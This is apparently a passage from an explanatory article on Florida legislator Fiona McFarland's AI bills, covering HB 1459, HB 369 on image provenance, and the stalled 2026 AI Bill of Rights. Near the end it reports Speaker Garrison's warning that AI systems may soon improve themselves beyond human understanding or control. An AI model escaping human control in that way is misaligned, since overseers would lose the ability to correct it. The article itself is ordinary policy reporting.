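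Legislators had to draft a ban with some care because of a 2002 Supreme Court decision, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors but involved no real children, because it covered too much lawful speech. The Court also noted that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests. The January text of HB 1459 reduced the risk of the same outcome by covering AI images only if they used an identifiable child, such as one whose photo was taken from social media.

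Finally, the bill created the Government Technology Modernization Council, an advisory body on AI and other new technology. The January text gave it 14 voting members: five senior state officials, seven outside experts and one legislator from each chamber. They would meet at least quarterly and send recommendations to the governor and Legislature every year. Their tasks included considering a code of ethics for the state's own AI systems and studying how criminals and hostile governments were using AI. They would also study whether to require provenance data for all images and audio made with generative AI.

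The Commerce Committee approved HB 1459 by 20–0, the Appropriations Committee by 25–0, and the Judiciary Committee also approved it, on February 21. Anna Eskamani, a Democrat, and three Republicans signed on as co-introducers. The Florida Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2024) records that the House set the bill aside on March 5 because its Senate companion, SB 1680, had passed. SB 1680 became chapter 2024-118 of Florida's laws.

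SB 1680 kept the council and created new crimes covering computer-generated sexual images of children. It left out the consumer protections that most resembled McFarland's privacy work, which were the disclosure rules for companies and state agencies and the $50,000 penalties. Two years later, senators were still trying to give Floridians a right to know when they were talking to an AI system.

McFarland also co-introduced HB 919, another member's bill, which became law in 2024. It requires some political advertisements to carry a disclosure if AI was used to create them.

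### HB 369 and the origin of an image

By early 2025 McFarland was discussing AI law with legislators in other states. She sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, chaired by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut. A list published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group that had coordinated the working group, shows that she was one of three Republicans among the committee's ten legislators.

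Lawmakers from the group had written an open letter, published by the IAPP, in favour of state action on AI. The transparency measures they listed included other states' rules on telling people when they were interacting with AI, and on digital watermarking, which marks a file as AI-made. They also warned that one member's model bill did not imply endorsement by the others. McFarland's seat on the committee therefore shows whom she was working with, but not which proposals she supported.

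HB 369, which McFarland filed on February 4, 2025, would have turned the council's study question about provenance into a legal duty. Technology for recording where a file came from and how people have changed it already existed, and an alliance that includes Adobe, Intel and Microsoft develops technical standards for it. The bill required provenance data to follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, but it did not name a specific standard.

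Suppose someone in Sarasota asks an AI image generator for a picture of a collapsed bridge after a hurricane. The Florida House of Representatives' *Provenance of Digital Content* (2025) explains that, under the final version of HB 369, the company behind the generator could attach provenance data to the picture. The data would state that AI had made the picture and name the company, but it could not identify the user unless the user wanted it to.

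The user then posts the picture on a social media platform. The platform would have to keep the data and let other users read it, either directly or by selecting a conspicuous marker. A worried neighbour could select the marker and learn that the picture was not evidence that the bridge had fallen. The company would also have to offer the public a free tool for reading the data.

But HB 369 would have worked best for people willing to disclose that they had used AI, because it let the company offer a tool for users to add the label instead of labelling the picture itself. Someone trying to spread a false report about a bridge would have no reason to use the tool, and the platform would then have no label to show. Users could also strip the data out before posting, and the bill did not hold platforms responsible when they did.

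Three committees approved the bill unanimously, and each adopted amendments that McFarland had written.

| Committee | Date in 2025 | Vote | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee | March 19 | 17–0 | Dropped the rules on election material and recording devices, and an emergency-management pilot; delayed the start to July 2026 |
| Economic Infrastructure Subcommittee | March 31 | 16–0 | Revised the definition of a social media platform |
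| Commerce Committee | April 15 | 25–0 | Dropped audio; limited developers' duties to what was technically feasible; exempted services offering only video games |

The first rewrite cut the most, including two provisions that would have helped people confirm that a genuine picture was genuine. One would have required certain recording devices to let their owners include provenance data, according to LobbyTools' *HB 369 Provenance of Digital Content* (2025). The other would have set up a pilot programme in the state's Division of Emergency Management, requiring the division to include the data in some of its own content. Without them, the bill was mostly about marking fakes, and a picture with no data could have been either an ordinary photograph or an AI image whose maker had removed the label.

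Dropping audio also mattered because it removed cloned voices from the bill. The council's remit in HB 1459 had covered both images and audio.

These changes made it cheaper for companies to comply with the bill. They no longer had to redesign cameras, and they could use another firm's technology instead of building their own. However, HB 369 applied to AI developers of any size, while McFarland's later privacy bills had exempted most small businesses. A start-up with a public image generator would have had the same duties as Google. House staff expected no cost to state or local government but did not estimate the cost to companies.

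Under HB 369, as under HB 1459, a violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, but the staff analysis mentions no ban on private lawsuits. According to the analysis, Florida's general law on such practices lets consumers ask a court to stop a violation, and those who lost money can recover their losses and legal fees. HB 369 therefore seems to have brought back, in a weaker form, the private enforcement that McFarland had left out a year earlier. Unlike her 2021 privacy bill, it did not offer fixed damages, so someone who was misled by a fake picture but lost no money would have had little to gain by suing.

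The House put HB 369 on its agenda for April 23, and McFarland filed another small amendment five days beforehand. The House postponed the bill that day and never returned to it, and HB 369 formally died on June 16, according to the Florida Senate's *Provenance of Digital Content* (2025). The official history gives no reason. The Senate companion, sponsored by Danny Burgess, died in the Ethics and Elections Committee, so a House vote probably would not have saved the bill that year.

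It had not lacked support from the other party. The only co-introducer was Fentrice Driskell, who led the House Democrats at the time.

### What McFarland has said about AI

McFarland has few reported remarks on AI, and the clearest concerns public records. At a hearing in early 2025, she said several local governments had told her they worried that questions their staff typed into AI systems would become public, Government Technology reported. Florida's Sunshine Law gives the public access to almost any record that a state or local agency makes or receives. If a city employee asked a chatbot for help with a sensitive personnel matter, a reporter might be able to request the conversation.

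Traci Lee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replied that its government products had extra administrative controls and that agencies could host one of them in their own cloud systems. Those features might help an agency secure its data, but they would not settle whether the law required the agency to release that data. Leo Schoonover, then chief technology officer of the state's digital service, suggested exempting AI work on cybersecurity incidents from disclosure, as Florida already did for other cybersecurity records.

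McFarland was passing on other officials' concern about a practical legal problem. Her comment does not show how dangerous she thinks AI is or whether she prefers state or federal rules.

### The AI Bill of Rights

Florida Republicans disagreed the following year over who should regulate AI. DeSantis wanted state rules, while President Trump was pushing for nationwide ones. Perez, then Speaker, wanted to leave national technology policy to the federal government, and he objected in an interview that DeSantis was giving the president's view too little weight, according to Jacksonville Today.

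In November 2025, Perez told House subcommittees to spend the week of December 8 studying AI, WFSU's *The Florida House will take a deep dive into artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. In his memo, he acknowledged that AI could harm education and emotionally vulnerable users. But he warned that "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences", WUSF (2025) reported. The meetings were for discussion, not setting policy, according to Orlando Weekly.

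McFarland's technology subcommittee held one of the hearings. Schoonover, by then at the Department of Health, urged the state to "set the floor, not the ceiling". In *Set the Floor, Not the Ceiling*, Loesel (2026) used the phrase to argue that Florida already had most of the law it needed. Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank whose staff had also spoken at the earlier hearing. He pointed out that Florida's 1967 law against using someone's likeness commercially without permission applies to AI images as well as photographs.

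That is a reasonable argument against new penalties for conduct that is already illegal. It is weaker against a bill like HB 369, because existing law mostly punishes deception after it happens, while provenance data would let people check an image before believing it.

The Senate went ahead anyway with SB 482, the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights. The bill would have required a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot, an AI system designed to act as a friend or partner. It would also have given people a right to know when they were communicating with AI and barred government agencies from contracting with AI firms tied to countries such as China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a national trade group, wrote to senators in January to oppose it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI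 Bill of Rights’* (2026).

The Senate passed the bill 35–2 on March 4, with only Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, both Republicans, voting against it, Costeines (2026) reported in *Florida Senate Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Unlikely*. Perez would not bring it to the House floor. DeSantis accused House leaders on social media of "blocking" the bill, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis’ artificial intelligence regulations stall in House*.

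The House version, HB 1395, came from Alex Rizo, who had taken over McFarland's education subcommittee. Like McFarland's earlier work, it restricted the sale and disclosure of users' personal information and let individuals sue. None of its four assigned committees heard the bill, and it died on March 13 in the first, McFarland's technology subcommittee.

DeSantis's allies tried again in a special session in April. The new bill reached the House and died on April 29, again in McFarland's subcommittee, according to the Florida Senate (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, credited Perez with its defeat and called him a "Profile in Courage" in an article of that name.

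As chair, McFarland had a formal role in both outcomes. But Perez had made his position clear, and even if her subcommittee had heard the bills, neither would have reached the floor without his support. The bills' failure is therefore poor evidence of what she thought of them.

Florida finished the 2026 session without a general AI law, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's Current Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. McFarland sponsored at most one AI bill that year, based on LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, which lists 16 bills and shows only two sponsors with more than one, neither of them McFarland. Whether she sponsored any is unconfirmed.

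### A new Speaker's warning

Garrison changed the House's position when he became Speaker on November 17, 2026. In his first speech, he urged members to act quickly on AI rather than wait for Washington as Perez had preferred, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves so fast that people could no longer understand or control them, and said many people in the technology industry expected this within a year or two.

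He also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI and oversee the state's technology services. Its work overlaps heavily with that of McFarland's old subcommittee, but it is a full committee. Neither its chair nor any AI bill from McFarland for the 2027 session has been confirmed.

A bill like HB 369 might advance more easily under Garrison than under Perez. But Garrison's warning was about losing control of AI systems that improve themselves, and neither HB 1459 nor HB 369 would have addressed that risk.
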